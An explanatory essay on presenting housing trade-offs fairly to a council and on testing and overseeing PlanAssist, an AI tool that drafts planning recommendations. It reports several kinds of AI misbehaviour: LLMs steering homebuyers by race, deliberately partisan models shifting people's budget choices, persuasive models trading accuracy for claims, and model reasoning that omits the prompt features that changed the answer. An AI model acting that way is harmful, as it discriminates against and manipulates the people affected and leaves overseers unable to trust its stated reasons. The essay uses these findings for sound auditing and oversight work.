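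In the government guide's worked example, changing the weights moves the runner-up ahead of the leader, by 83 points to 82.5. But the runner-up's score on the first criterion is 40 when the guide introduces the scores and 80 when it applies the weights, with no explanation. If the score were still 40, the runner-up would total 75 and the original leader would win under both sets of weights. An assistant should let readers trace every total back to its scores, and flag any score that has changed since the previous version.

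### Time and people

New homes cost money at once and produce benefits for decades, so they look worse when assessed over a short period. Suppose a scheme costs £20 million and produces benefits of £1 million a year. Before discounting, it loses £10 million over ten years and gains £40 million over 60 years. At a constant discount rate of 3%, the gain over 60 years is about £7.7 million and the scheme breaks even after about 31 years. An assistant that reports the break-even year shows councillors how far ahead they need to look for the scheme to be worthwhile.

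Standard time horizons can also make unlike options hard to compare. The UK government's Green Book sets 60 years for new buildings and 30 for refurbishments. If the council compares building homes on the field with repairing empty flats elsewhere, it will count 30 more years of benefits for the new homes. Some of that difference may be real, because new buildings tend to last longer, but the page should also show both options over the same period.

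Grouping people can hide a conflict between them. Moving from plan A to plan C lowers the neighbours' score from 10 to 3 and raises the renters' from 3 to 8. If the page merges the two groups into "existing residents", the average falls from 6.5 to 5.5, and C looks slightly worse for everyone who lives in the town. An assistant should report an average only if it also reports the groups inside it, and should split a group further when its members disagree.

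The Treasury has a formula for giving poorer groups more weight:

welfare weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

The formula uses incomes adjusted for household size. A group with half the national median income has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, so a rent saving of £1,000 counts as about £2,460. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. With an exponent of 1, the saving would count as £2,000. Analysts have to show the unweighted figures alongside the weighted ones, so a councillor who rejects the formula can see the result without it.

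### Order, colours, wording and defaults

Listing the plans from highest score to lowest makes the ranking look settled. Listing them by number of homes is better, but it puts the park at one end and the towers at the other, so B and C, between them, may look like natural compromises. An officer can test whether the order affects people's choices by reversing the list for half of a test group.

Colours can make small differences in score look large. Suppose scores of 0 to 2 are red on the field's table. Plans A and D each have at least one red cell, while B and C have none. If red covers 0 to 3, C also has a red cell, and B alone looks safe. A councillor who avoids any plan with a red cell is in effect judging each plan by its worst-off group. The page should show the cut-offs and the number in every cell, which also helps readers who cannot tell red from green.

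Wording can matter a great deal, as Monkkonen and Manville (2019) found in *Opposition to development or opposition to developers?*, a survey of over 1,300 adults in Los Angeles County. Each person read about a proposed apartment building on their own block, somewhat larger than the buildings around it. A control group read only this description, which mentioned the city's need for homes. The other groups also read one argument their neighbours were making against the building.

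| Argument | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 28% |
| Strain on local services | 49% | 35% |
| Traffic and parking | 45% | 37% |
| Neighbourhood character | 37% | 43% |
| Developer's profit | 33% | 48% |

Opposition was 20 percentage points higher among people who read about the developer's profit. With about 270 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly lie between 12 and 28 points. The five-point difference between the profit and character arguments could easily be due to chance. The profit text also mentioned that the developer had a special permit to build more densely, and that the neighbours thought planners should not be "making developers rich". The experiment therefore cannot separate dislike of profit from dislike of special treatment.

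A follow-up question described a package of extra parking, a donation to the local school and street improvements. When the developer volunteered the package, 63% of respondents said it made them more supportive, compared with 50% when the city required it at the developer's expense, although the neighbourhood would have received the same benefits in both cases.

Some people reasonably care who gains from a public decision, so leaving out the developer's profit would not make the page neutral. The assistant can report the profit as it reports everyone else's gains, without adjectives and outside the headline, for example "developer: expected profit of £3 million". If the developer needs special permission, the assistant should list that on a separate line.

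Experiments from 2025 suggest that talking to an assistant can also sway a decision. Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Americans talk to an LLM that leaned left, right or neither way. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget between services such as policing and welfare. They moved towards the model's leaning, even when it conflicted with their own party's. The researchers had made the models partisan on purpose, so the result doesn't show that ordinary assistants lean that far.

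Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well LLMs could persuade nearly 77,000 people in the UK on political issues. The models persuaded people largely by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A briefing full of factual claims can therefore be one-sided and partly wrong.

The AI company Anthropic published a test of even-handedness in November 2025. It compares the depth and quality of a model's answers to matching requests from opposing political sides. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. A Claude model graded the answers. The scores are a year old, and fairness between American parties reveals little about fairness between neighbours and future tenants. But council officers could use the same method by asking an assistant for the best case for the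 park and the best case for the towers, then comparing the evidence and the number of caveats in each.

Sliders set to equal weights by default look fair, but Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, assumed that people start with equal weights and adjust them too little. Marttunen and colleagues found no evidence of a general pull towards equal weights in their 61 cases, so the effect may depend on how analysts ask for the weights. In the example of the field, equal weights give the neighbours 25%, and a councillor who raises this to 30% will still see plan D ranked first. The software could leave the sliders blank until the user sets them, or start different users at different points and compare their final settings.

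### Switching points for the field

Instead of choosing one set of weights, an assistant can report where the winner changes. Let w be the weight on the neighbours, and divide the rest equally between the other three groups. The four totals are

A = 10w + (1 − w) × 3/3 = 1 + 9w

B = 6w + (1 − w) × 12/3 = 4 + 2w

C = 3w + (1 − w) × 22/3 ≈ 7.33 − 4.33w

D = 0 + (1 − w) × 26/3 ≈ 8.67 − 8.67w

D and C tie when w is about 0.31, and C and A tie when it is 0.475.

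| Weight on the neighbours | Plan with the highest total |
|---|---|
| Below 31% | D: 260 homes |
| 31% to 47.5% | C: 150 homes |
| Above 47.5% | A: keep the park |

A ranking with equal weights would show only that D comes first. The switching points also show that D loses its lead if the neighbours' weight rises from 25% to just over 31%. A councillor who would give the neighbours 35% and a colleague who would give them 45% both end up with C, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. Someone who wants the park can see that the neighbours would need nearly half the weight, and has to defend giving that much to one group.

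These figures assume that the other groups share the remaining weight equally, so the assistant should vary that split too. If the developer's profit has no weight, and renters and future residents share the rest, D never wins once the neighbours have any weight. C wins until the neighbours have about 48%, and then A wins, which is almost the same switching point as before.

Plan B never appears in the table of winners because, as the comparison of aggregation rules showed, no set of positive weights can select it. The page still needs to include it, because a councillor who puts the worst-off group first would choose it. Its total also depends least on the disputed weight. As the neighbours' weight rises from zero to 100%, B's total stays between 4 and 6, while D's falls from 8.67 to zero.

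B is also close to winning. When the neighbours' weight is 47.5%, B scores 4.95, while A and C tie at about 5.28. If the analysts had given B a 7 for the neighbours instead of a 6, it would win at any weight between about 45% and 50%. One point is well within the error of most scores of this kind, so an assistant that lists only the winners could drop a plan because of how one score was rounded.

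### Whether advice can be neutral

An adviser has to make each of these choices, and so may be unable to be neutral. Defenders of what philosophers call the value-free ideal accept that values influence which questions researchers study and what people do with the results, but hold that values should not influence what researchers conclude from the evidence. The best argument for this is that councillors answer to voters, so an analyst who slips political preferences into a forecast makes a decision that belongs to them.

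The philosopher Heather Douglas criticised the value-free ideal in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). Suppose a drainage model gives an 8% chance that plan D will flood nearby basements. An officer who writes "no significant flood risk" has decided that 8% is low enough, which depends on how bad a flooded basement would be. Defenders of the ideal can reply that the officer should report the 8% and let councillors judge whether it is acceptable, much as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956. This is good practice for an assistant, but it does not remove every judgement, because the modeller also had to choose which rainfall records to trust and may have done so with the consequences of a mistake in mind.

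Douglas argues that values can help advisers decide how much evidence is enough, but can never take the place of evidence. Because flooding is serious, an officer may ask for more proof that the basements are safe, but the officer may not raise the 8% figure to help the neighbours.

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes an adviser, the honest broker, who clarifies and widens the range of options instead of arguing for one. Pielke contrasts this role with the "stealth issue advocate", who promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science. The honest broker is a good model for a council's assistant, which has no mandate to choose. But the broker still has to decide which options are worth including, because nobody can present all of them.

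Edenhofer and Kowarsch want advisers to help people reconsider their goals as well as their options. In their approach, researchers and the people affected first define the problem together. Researchers then map several alternative pathways, each made up of goals, the means to reach them and the practical consequences, including side effects. People may revise the goals once they see the consequences. After a decision, researchers check what happened.

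Their main example is climate policy. A plan to limit warming at the lowest cost might rely on large amounts of bioenergy, which could raise food prices and cause emissions from cleared land. Food security would then become a goal too, and people might even reconsider the warming limit. Similarly, the council may start with a goal of 150 homes on the field. If the map shows that the neighbours would lose most of their only park, the goal might become 150 homes somewhere in the town, which brings the station car park back into the comparison.

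Edenhofer co-chaired the climate panel's working group on cutting emissions, which used the approach to some extent. The group's 2014 report explored the implications of several levels of ambition without recommending one. This is evidence that a large group of experts can work this way, but not that governments made better decisions as a result. Edenhofer and Kowarsch concede that the mapping takes a lot of time, that some policymakers do not want their preferred option challenged, and that many conflicts remain afterwards. A full mapping exercise would make sense for a local plan but not for a loft extension.

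They also argue that no facts are free of values, since even a preference for consistent theories is a value. This threatens fair advice less than it may seem to, because preferring consistent measurements does not favour neighbours over renters, whereas dropping plan B or merging two groups does favour someone. The choices that favour someone are few enough for a council to list, along with who made each one.

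### A one-page comparison

A page for the field could begin with what each group would get. These invented details fit the analysts' scores, which appear in brackets.

| | A: keep the park | B: 60 homes | C: 150 homes | D: 260 homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Whole park stays (10) | Two-thirds stays (6) | A third stays (3) | No park, 20 gardens in winter shade (0) |
| Renters in the town | No low-rent homes (3) | 10 low-rent homes (4) | 45 low-rent homes (8) | 30 low-rent homes (6) |
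| Developer | No profit (0) | £2 million (4) | £3 million (6) | £5 million (10) |
| Future residents | No homes (0) | 60 homes (4) | 150 homes (8) | 260 homes (10) |

The rest of the page would cover the judgements behind the comparison.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is uncertain | The renters' scores for C and D could each be a point higher or lower, because the effect on nearby rents is unclear. That could reverse D's lead of 26 to 25 when all groups count equally. |
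| Whose views are missing | Analysts estimated the future residents' scores. Nobody has surveyed households on the housing register. |
| Who made which judgement | The analysts set the scores. The head of planning chose the four plans and rejected a fifth, with 400 homes, because it failed the flood rules. The committee has not decided whether the developer's profit should count. |
| What would change the answer | With profit counted, D leads if the neighbours' weight is below 31%, C up to 47.5% and A above that. With profit left out, C leads up to 48%. Putting the worst-off group first selects B. |
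| What happens without a decision | The field stays a park, as in plan A. The committee votes on 12 March. |
| Officer's recommendation | Plan C, because it leads with or without the developer's profit when the neighbours' weight is between 31% and 47%. The officer signs this entry. |

The flawed page below uses the same scores and gets its arithmetic right.

| Line on the flawed page | Fault |
|---|---|
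| "Unlocking the field: three options" | "Unlocking" treats a park in daily use as wasted land. The page omits plan B and gives no reason. |
| "Plan D: 65%, green. Plan C: 62.5%, amber." | A cut-off at 65% turns a lead of one point in 40 into a difference in colour. |
| "All groups count equally." | The page does not mention that D leads C only because the developer's profit counts. |
| "Existing residents score plan D at 3 out of 10." | The average combines the renters' 6 with the neighbours' 0. |
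| "260 more homes than doing nothing" | The page measures the gain from the present situation but not the loss of the park. |
| "Adequate open space remains nearby." | The page gives no distance, no standard and no name for whoever decided it was adequate. |
| "Approve plan D", with the box already ticked | A councillor has to act to choose anything else. |

Before a page goes to committee, an officer can test it on a dozen people by asking neighbours what renters would miss out on under plan A, and renters what the neighbours would lose under plan D. This is a better test than asking whether the page seems biased, because people on opposite sides often each think that a fair report favours the other side. If most readers of the flawed page cannot answer the question about plan D, the officer should put the neighbours' loss on its own line and test the page again.

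## Testing an assistant's recommendations and keeping officials answerable

PlanAssist, which the government first called Augmented Planning Decisions, drafts recommendations on householder applications, and an officer accepts or rejects them. Planning Portal reported a £10 million tender for the work in November 2025, which required bidders to build a working prototype for planners to judge. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the AI company Faculty won a contract worth £8.2 million, according to the government's June 2026 press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*.

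### From application to draft report

Google DeepMind's Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, and Faculty's Maltby and Leow (2026), in *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, describe most of the process. Blake (2026), in *PlanAssist Cuts UK Planning Time by 58% in Pilots*, adds some details about the documents. Put together, the steps are roughly these:

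1. The tool processes the form, drawings and photographs and flags anything missing.
2. It checks the site for constraints, such as listed buildings and protected trees, and retrieves past decisions on the property.
3. It lists the national and local policies that apply, gives a first view on whether the proposal complies with each, and cites the passage.
4. It summarises the letters from neighbours and consultees.
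5. It recommends approval, approval with conditions, or refusal.
6. It drafts the officer's report, including the reasons and any conditions.

The officer can open each step to see the information behind it, edit the text and overrule the result.

Suppose a family wants a rear extension four metres deep, and their neighbour objects that it will darken her kitchen. Steps 1 to 4 mostly save the officer from searching through files, but step 5 produces a recommendation. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) says that weighing the impact on people's homes "remains with the officer, and that will not change". But if the tool recommends approval despite the neighbour's objection, it has treated her loss of light as small enough to accept. The officer may weigh the loss again, but starts from a draft that already includes a judgement about it.

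The early steps can also go wrong because applicants enter information in different formats and leave some of it out. MHCLG Digital is consulting on a compulsory data standard for applications, which should help. Until councils adopt it, an officer should check at least the measurements the recommendation depends on.

### What the 58% leaves out

Barnet, Camden and Dorset began testing the tool in May 2026, and the trial is now expanding to 12 more councils. In June, the government expected to add nine or ten.

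Larter and Thacker reported a cut of "up to 58%" in officers' working time, so the typical saving is presumably smaller. A 58% cut would save almost three hours on a five-hour case, but the family at number 12 would hear sooner only if its application also spent less time in a queue. If the government meets its four-week target, officers will have about a week after the 21-day comment period to read what neighbours wrote and decide.

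The figure does not measure the quality of decisions, the number of errors or the effects on neighbours, and it would improve if officers stopped checking the drafts. A council could measure quality by having a second officer decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft, and by recording every wrong measurement, missed policy and omitted objection. A year after building finishes, it could also ask the household that built and its neighbours whether the report described the effects correctly.

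According to the press release, there are about 350,000 applications a year, and nearly 70% of them, or roughly 245,000, come from householders. If a national rollout changed the outcome of even 1% of householder applications for no good reason, it would affect about 2,450 a year.

### Why a large estate would be harder

Householder applications are a sensible place to start testing an assistant. A rear extension, for example, affects the applicant and a few neighbours, most of whom the council can write to. The main effects are on light, privacy and appearance, and the council has usually decided hundreds of similar cases.

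An estate of 500 homes affects far more people than an extension does, including future residents who will not comment on the application. The developer negotiates over affordable homes and the cost of a school. Policies that rarely conflict over an extension do conflict over an estate, because the same field may be good for housing need and bad for flood risk. Maltby and Leow leave such trade-offs to the officer, which is reasonable when a case contains one or two. For the estate, trade-offs make up most of the decision. A list of policies with a verdict beside each would not resolve them, and a single recommendation would hide them.

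A council should therefore not treat success with house extensions as evidence that the tool can recommend a decision on a housing estate. It could still use the tool to find policies and check documents. The recommendation would need a comparison that shows each group's losses separately, and councillors rather than an officer would often make the decision.

### Does the officer really decide?

Everyone involved in PlanAssist promises that a human will make the decision. Larter and Thacker write that officers "review every line the tool generates". But MHCLG Digital also has a long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions". That goal is hard to reconcile with human review, because an officer needs time to read every line, look at the drawings and consider a neighbour's letter.

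Evidence from other public services suggests that the right to overrule a program does little by itself. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the digital rights group Panoptykon reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. It is more likely that clerks lacked the time or confidence to disagree than that the program was nearly always right, because it relied on a short interview.

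Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better when a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were more likely to depart from the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had other information about the family and used it. A planning officer who has visited the site, rather than only reading the tool's summary, is in a similar position.

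In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments conducted in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This counts against the idea that officials trust anything a computer produces. It is less reassuring about PlanAssist, because people can also follow human advice too readily, and a survey experiment does not reproduce the workload of an official with forty open cases. In one of the experiments with members of the public, people followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. The civil servants did not, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made them wary.

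Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green proposed that agencies show that oversight works before they rely on it. A council can do this with records it could easily keep.

### Recording the officer's view first

An officer could look at the drawings, photographs and letters, then write down a provisional outcome and the main reason for it before opening the assistant's recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several designs of this kind in 2021, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. People followed wrong AI suggestions less often when they had to think before seeing or accepting them than when the AI just added an explanation. They also liked these designs least. The participants were not officials, so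 a council should check whether the method works for planning.

The layout of the screen matters for the same reason. The picture with GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form under a green stamp that reads "PlanAssist Recommended Approval". If the working screen is similar, the officer sees the recommendation, in a reassuring colour, before reading the neighbour's letter.

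Recording both the officer's first view and the tool's recommendation also shows who changes their mind. In this invented example, a council has recorded 300 cases, and the two differed in 50 of them.

| First view of the officer | Recommendation of the tool | Cases | Officer switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Approve | 30 | 24 |
| Approve | Refuse | 20 | 4 |

When officers initially disagreed with the tool, they changed their view in 80% of the cases where it recommended approval and 20% of those where it recommended refusal. The tool's reasons may have been better when it recommended approval, so a senior officer should review the 24 cases where officers switched to approval, without knowing who recommended what. If most of them look like bad approvals, the officers were not deciding independently. Without a record of the officers' first views, the council would have only 300 signed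 reports, which would not reveal the problem.

The extra step might take ten minutes per case, which would reduce the time saved. A council could require it for every contested application and a random tenth of the rest.

### Acceptance tests

Before relying on the tool's recommendations, a council can test it on copies of old cases, changing one thing at a time. It should first rerun each file unchanged, as when testing a summariser. The pass marks below are illustrative, and councillors should set the real ones because deciding how many errors to accept is a value judgement.

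| Test | What the council changes | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Identity swap | Exchanges the names of applicant and objector, or uses names that suggest another ethnic group | At most 3 more changed outcomes in 300 cases than on an unchanged rerun, with no group favoured |
| Reversed letters | Puts the same letters in the opposite order | Same limit, and the report lists the same points |
| Duplicate letters | Adds 50 copies of one objection | Same limit, and the report gives the reason once |
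| Missing group | Deletes every letter from one side of the site | The report still gives the measured loss of light there in all 50 cases |
| Changed building | Moves the extension closer or adds a window facing the neighbour | The report covers the new effect in at least 48 of 50 cases |
| Past appeals | Hides the inspector's decision | The tool matches at least 70 of 100 allowed appeals and 70 of 100 dismissed ones |

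A tool that recommended approval for everything would pass any test that only swapped names or shuffled letters, so the tests also need to include changes that ought to matter. When a test removes one group's letters, the report should still include the loss of light at number 14, because the tool should work that out from the drawings whether or not the neighbour writes. But if she sends the only photograph of a flooded drain, the council should expect the report to change when her letter is deleted.

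Some personal facts are also relevant. A disabled applicant may need the extension for a downstairs bathroom, and the council can give weight to that. The identity swap should keep such facts and change only the names. Better still, the council could remove names before the tool processes the file, because permission normally goes with the land. It would still need to run the test by varying addresses and writing styles, which can also suggest who somebody is.

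A pass is weaker evidence when the test uses fewer cases. If no outcome changes in 100 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With 300 cases, that limit falls to about 1%. The direction of the changes also matters. If 20 outcomes change and 15 of them go against applicants with Bangladeshi names, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time.

The council can test the tool on past appeals, which an independent inspector has already judged. It should choose appeals decided after the model's training data ends, since inspectors' decisions are public and the model may have memorised older ones. Scoring allowed and dismissed appeals separately would show whether the tool always gives the same answer. But nearly all these cases began with a refusal, so they are a poor test of whether the tool would wrongly approve applications. To check for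 that, the council could ask three experienced officers from elsewhere to review 50 approvals without seeing the tool's reports.

### The racial steering audit

*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026), an audit of housing advice in the United States, is a good model for the identity swap. It tested seven LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, for steering, which means guiding people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of a characteristic such as race. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids steering. Investigators traditionally catch estate agents doing it by sending them pairs of similar buyers of different races, and the audit used much the same method.

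They asked each model to recommend five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, White or of no stated race. One prompt gave no preferences. Another added one of four sets of preferences, such as a family's wish for safety and community, and a third also told the model to work out the buyer's priorities before it answered. That makes nine combinations of prompt and preference, which the team ran 20 times for each identity and city:

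9 × 4 identities × 4 cities × 20 runs = 2,880 runs per model

or 20,160 in all. The team then calculated how strongly the chance of recommending a zip code rose with the share of residents of the buyer's race.

Even when buyers stated no preferences, some models steered Black and White buyers towards areas with more people of their own race in all four cities. Adding preferences typically increased the number of models that steered buyers this way. In Chicago, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black buyers with the family preferences to mostly Black areas on the South Side, many of them with high poverty and low incomes, while other buyers with the same preferences were mostly sent to the North Side. A council that tested for bias by swapping names on bare application forms could therefore miss a bias that appears only when the file contains letters and personal details.

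Houston was an exception to the pattern, because once the prompts included preferences, the models stopped steering Black buyers towards Black areas and sometimes steered them away. Instructing the models to infer priorities first often weakened the steering of Black buyers but sometimes reversed the steering of Hispanic buyers, so it did not fix the problem. Barnet's test results may not hold in Dorset, and a council that changes the prompt to remove a bias has to run the whole test again.

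The audit does not show that PlanAssist is biased, because the models it tested are now old and recommending a neighbourhood is not the same as judging an extension. For their main measure, Samad and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each identity, so a positive correlation for White buyers might partly reflect what the model recommends to everyone. A council should avoid this problem by comparing the two versions of each file directly.

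### Reasons, equality and appeals

When a council refuses permission or attaches conditions, it must state its reasons clearly and precisely in the decision notice. An officer who grants permission under delegated powers must also keep a written record of the reasons. The courts accept brief reasons, but a reader must be able to understand how the decision-maker resolved the main points in dispute. The neighbour at number 14 could not tell from "The proposal is acceptable in terms of amenity" how the officer had assessed the effect on light in her kitchen.

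When an assistant drafts the report, an officer can easily give reasons that were never their own. Larter and Thacker say that the tool records its work at every step to provide an audit trail. The trail helps in checking which documents and policies the tool used, but it is weaker evidence of why the model preferred one outcome. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a prompt could change language models' answers, while the models' written reasoning hardly ever mentioned those features. An applicant's name could likewise affect a recommendation without appearing in the trail, so the council needs the identity swap as well.

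The duty to have due regard to equality falls on each council, not on the supplier. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached the same duty in its use of facial recognition. The force had never checked for itself whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer would not release details of its training data for commercial reasons. A council using PlanAssist should therefore get test results it can examine, and its contract should require the supplier to allow the tests.

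Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a significant decision about a person counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. The person must then be able to find out about the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. An officer's signature after twenty seconds might not count as meaningful involvement, and the record of the officer's first view would help a council show that its officers do more than sign. Fully automated decisions would probably need new legislation anyway, because local government law lets councils delegate decisions to committees and officers but does not mention software.

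Central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. Councils are only encouraged to publish them, so a resident may have to ask whether an AI assistant drafted the planning report on the house next door.

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses it classes as high-risk, including oversight by people who understand the tendency to over-rely on a machine. These rules start to apply in December 2027. The list of high-risk uses does not include planning applications, but it does include tools that assess eligibility for essential public assistance, so a program that ranks people for social housing may well be covered. The Act does not normally bind an English council, but a supplier that sells in both England and the EU may build to its standard.

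If the council refuses the extension, the family has 12 weeks to appeal. The neighbour cannot appeal an approval, but she can go to court or complain to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman. The Ombudsman can find fault and recommend a remedy but cannot cancel the permission. A council that monitors only appeals will therefore miss the tool's bad approvals.

### The London inquiry and the professions

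The Planning and Regeneration Committee of the London Assembly, which scrutinises the city's mayor, is investigating the use of AI in planning. The Assembly's *How is AI being used in planning in London?* (2026) sets out the committee's question. The Assembly announced in late November that the investigation would continue, so the committee has yet to settle on recommendations.

The full London Assembly has already objected to a related change, the national scheme that leaves decisions on extensions and small housing developments to officers. In September it asked the mayor to lobby against the scheme, saying that removing councillors' oversight "reduces public trust". Another motion, which called for committees to regain power over developments of up to nine homes, passed by eight votes to seven. That motion also covered green belt land and the mayor's own powers, so the close vote doesn't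 show how members felt about committees alone.

With no committee to review extensions, an officer who accepts a poor draft will not have to defend it in public. London Forum (2026), which represents the city's civic societies, wants councils to publish all comments and objections in full. Neighbours could then compare their letters with the tool's summary of them.

Most professional bodies have given conditional support. Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, welcomed the experiment provided that architects and planners keep oversight of design. He cited a survey in which 80% of practices had suffered significant delays from planning backlogs and over 10% had abandoned projects. The Planning Inspectorate, whose inspectors will hear the appeals, says that under its own AI guidance, people remain responsible. The Planning Officers Society called Extract,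 a government tool that digitises old documents, a "game changing" advance, but in the quoted statement it did not endorse a tool that recommends refusals.

The most relevant rule for individual officers may be the Royal Town Planning Institute's code of conduct, which requires members to exercise independent professional judgement. An officer who passes on an assistant's draft without forming their own view would struggle to meet that requirement.

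### When testing causes delay

Tests take time, and delay also harms people. The family at number 12 may have a baby sleeping in the living room while it waits for a decision. Time that officers spend on extensions also leaves them less for new homes, and the people waiting for those homes will not appear in an audit.

Suppose a council handles 1,000 householder applications a year and the tool saves two hours on each. If testing delays the tool by three months, the council loses 500 hours of officers' time, about a third of one officer's year. If those hours would have brought forward a decision on 60 flats by a month, 60 households each wait a month longer. This harm is real but indirect, because the tool only processes extensions and something else may be holding up the flats.

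The tests need not cause all of that delay. A computer can run hundreds of old cases overnight while officers work as before, and people have to read only the changed outcomes and a sample of the reports. If the reading takes 150 hours, the tool would save that much time within a month. The government could also run the main tests once for all 15 councils, and each council could add a smaller set of local cases. After a model update, the council could repeat the automatic tests before officers use the new version.

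Critics of audits are right that nobody tests human officers like this. Two officers may well disagree about one extension in ten, so it would be unreasonable to reject a tool for being inconsistent in one case out of fifty. Where it can, a council should give the tool and its present officers the same old files and compare the results. There is still a reason to be stricter with the tool, because a fault in PlanAssist could recur in every council that uses it, while an officer's blind spot affects only one caseload.

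A council can also keep using parts of an assistant that fails a test. If swapping names changes the outcomes, for example, the council can switch off the recommendation and the draft reasons but keep the parts that find policies, check documents and retrieve past decisions. The officer would then write the paragraph about the neighbour's kitchen. Officers would save less time than with the full assistant, but the family would still get its answer sooner than without one.
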